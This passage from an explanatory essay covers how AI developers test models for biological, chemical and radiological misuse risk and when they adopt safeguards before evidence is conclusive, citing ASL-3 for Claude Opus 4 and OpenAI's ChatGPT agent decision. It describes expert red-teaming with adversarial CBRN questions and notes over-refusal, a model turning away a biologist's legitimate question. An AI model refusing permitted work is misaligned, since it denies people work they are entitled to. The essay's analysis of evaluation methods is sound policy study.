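Developers can compensate for uncertain tests with a *safety buffer*, a margin between the score that triggers action and the level of ability that would be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes buffers measured in months of expected progress or in the computing power used for training. A six-month buffer would be too short if the developer planned to wait for the results of an eight-month trial.

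Forecasts are less hazardous than benchmarks, and experts can make them before a model exists. But they can be badly wrong, as they were about the Active Site trial. Forecasts are most useful for deciding whether to run a trial. Researchers can ask experts what they would conclude from a null result and from a positive one. If both conclusions support the same safeguard, the trial is unnecessary.

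In controlled expert testing, a few vetted specialists question the model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. For example, Google asked specialists to judge whether two Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This method is quick, doesn't train novices, and can uncover dangerous answers that no benchmark tests for. Vaccaro and colleagues object that it usually lacks a comparison with ordinary tools and that it ends when harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could act on it.

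These methods work best in order of increasing exposure: benchmarks, then expert testing, then a trial. If benchmarks and expert testing both show that a model can't do the relevant work, a trial is unlikely to be worth its risk. If the experts find dangerous answers that are easy to follow, a developer can block those answers immediately, without a trial. A trial is most useful when the model can provide a lot of relevant information, it is unclear whether people could use it, and the available safeguards are expensive enough that the answer matters.

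### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out after Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests.

Anthropic had evidence from its trial of attack planning, but Gupta and colleagues report that each group had only about eight to ten people. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that its policy allows it to use a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it. The company said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 after release.

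OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability. The threshold for High was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. The system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, gives the same explanation.

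The decision about ChatGPT agent led to safeguards that included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some of them for expert review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative praised the decision in *Risky Business*, calling this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies.

Amazon's decision to add radiological safeguards, which Gupta and colleagues described in 2026, depended more directly on a trial. But some of the trial's thresholds were debatable. One was the share of past plots that had led to the use of a weapon. Experts' estimates of how often a plan would do the same were compared with this share. The threshold was 55% for chemical plans but only 7% for radiological ones, because past radiological plotters had nearly always failed. The radiological plans passed, with an estimate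 of 23%. The chemical plans, at 11%, fell far below their threshold but would have passed the radiological one.

Even a positive trial result can leave room for judgment. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists' scores rose, but nobody produced a fully workable plan. A developer worried about partial progress could treat this result as a reason for stronger safeguards, while one concerned only with complete plans might not.

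Precaution makes sense when a safeguard is cheap and reversible and the possible harm is severe. In the constructed example, eight months without the safeguard would cause about $13 million in harm on average (20% × $100 million × 8 ÷ 12), while eight months with it would cost about $7 million. The developer should therefore add the safeguard first and run any trial afterwards.

But precaution has drawbacks that a developer may not notice. If the model refuses a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist may switch to another product. Peppin and colleagues object to policies that rely on poorly supported threat models, and want governments to examine every step between a chatbot's answer and an attack. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) are more worried about the danger, but they also want governments to identify which risks to prioritize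 and what testing would be adequate. Without such priorities, a company could spend heavily on blocking harmless questions and neglect a more dangerous use of its model.

Once a precautionary safeguard is in place, the main reason for a trial is to find out whether the developer can relax it. This gives the developer a financial reason to pay for the trial, but also a reason to prefer a small one, because small trials usually produce null results. Before the trial begins, an outside reviewer should therefore approve the sample size and the effect that the trial must rule out.
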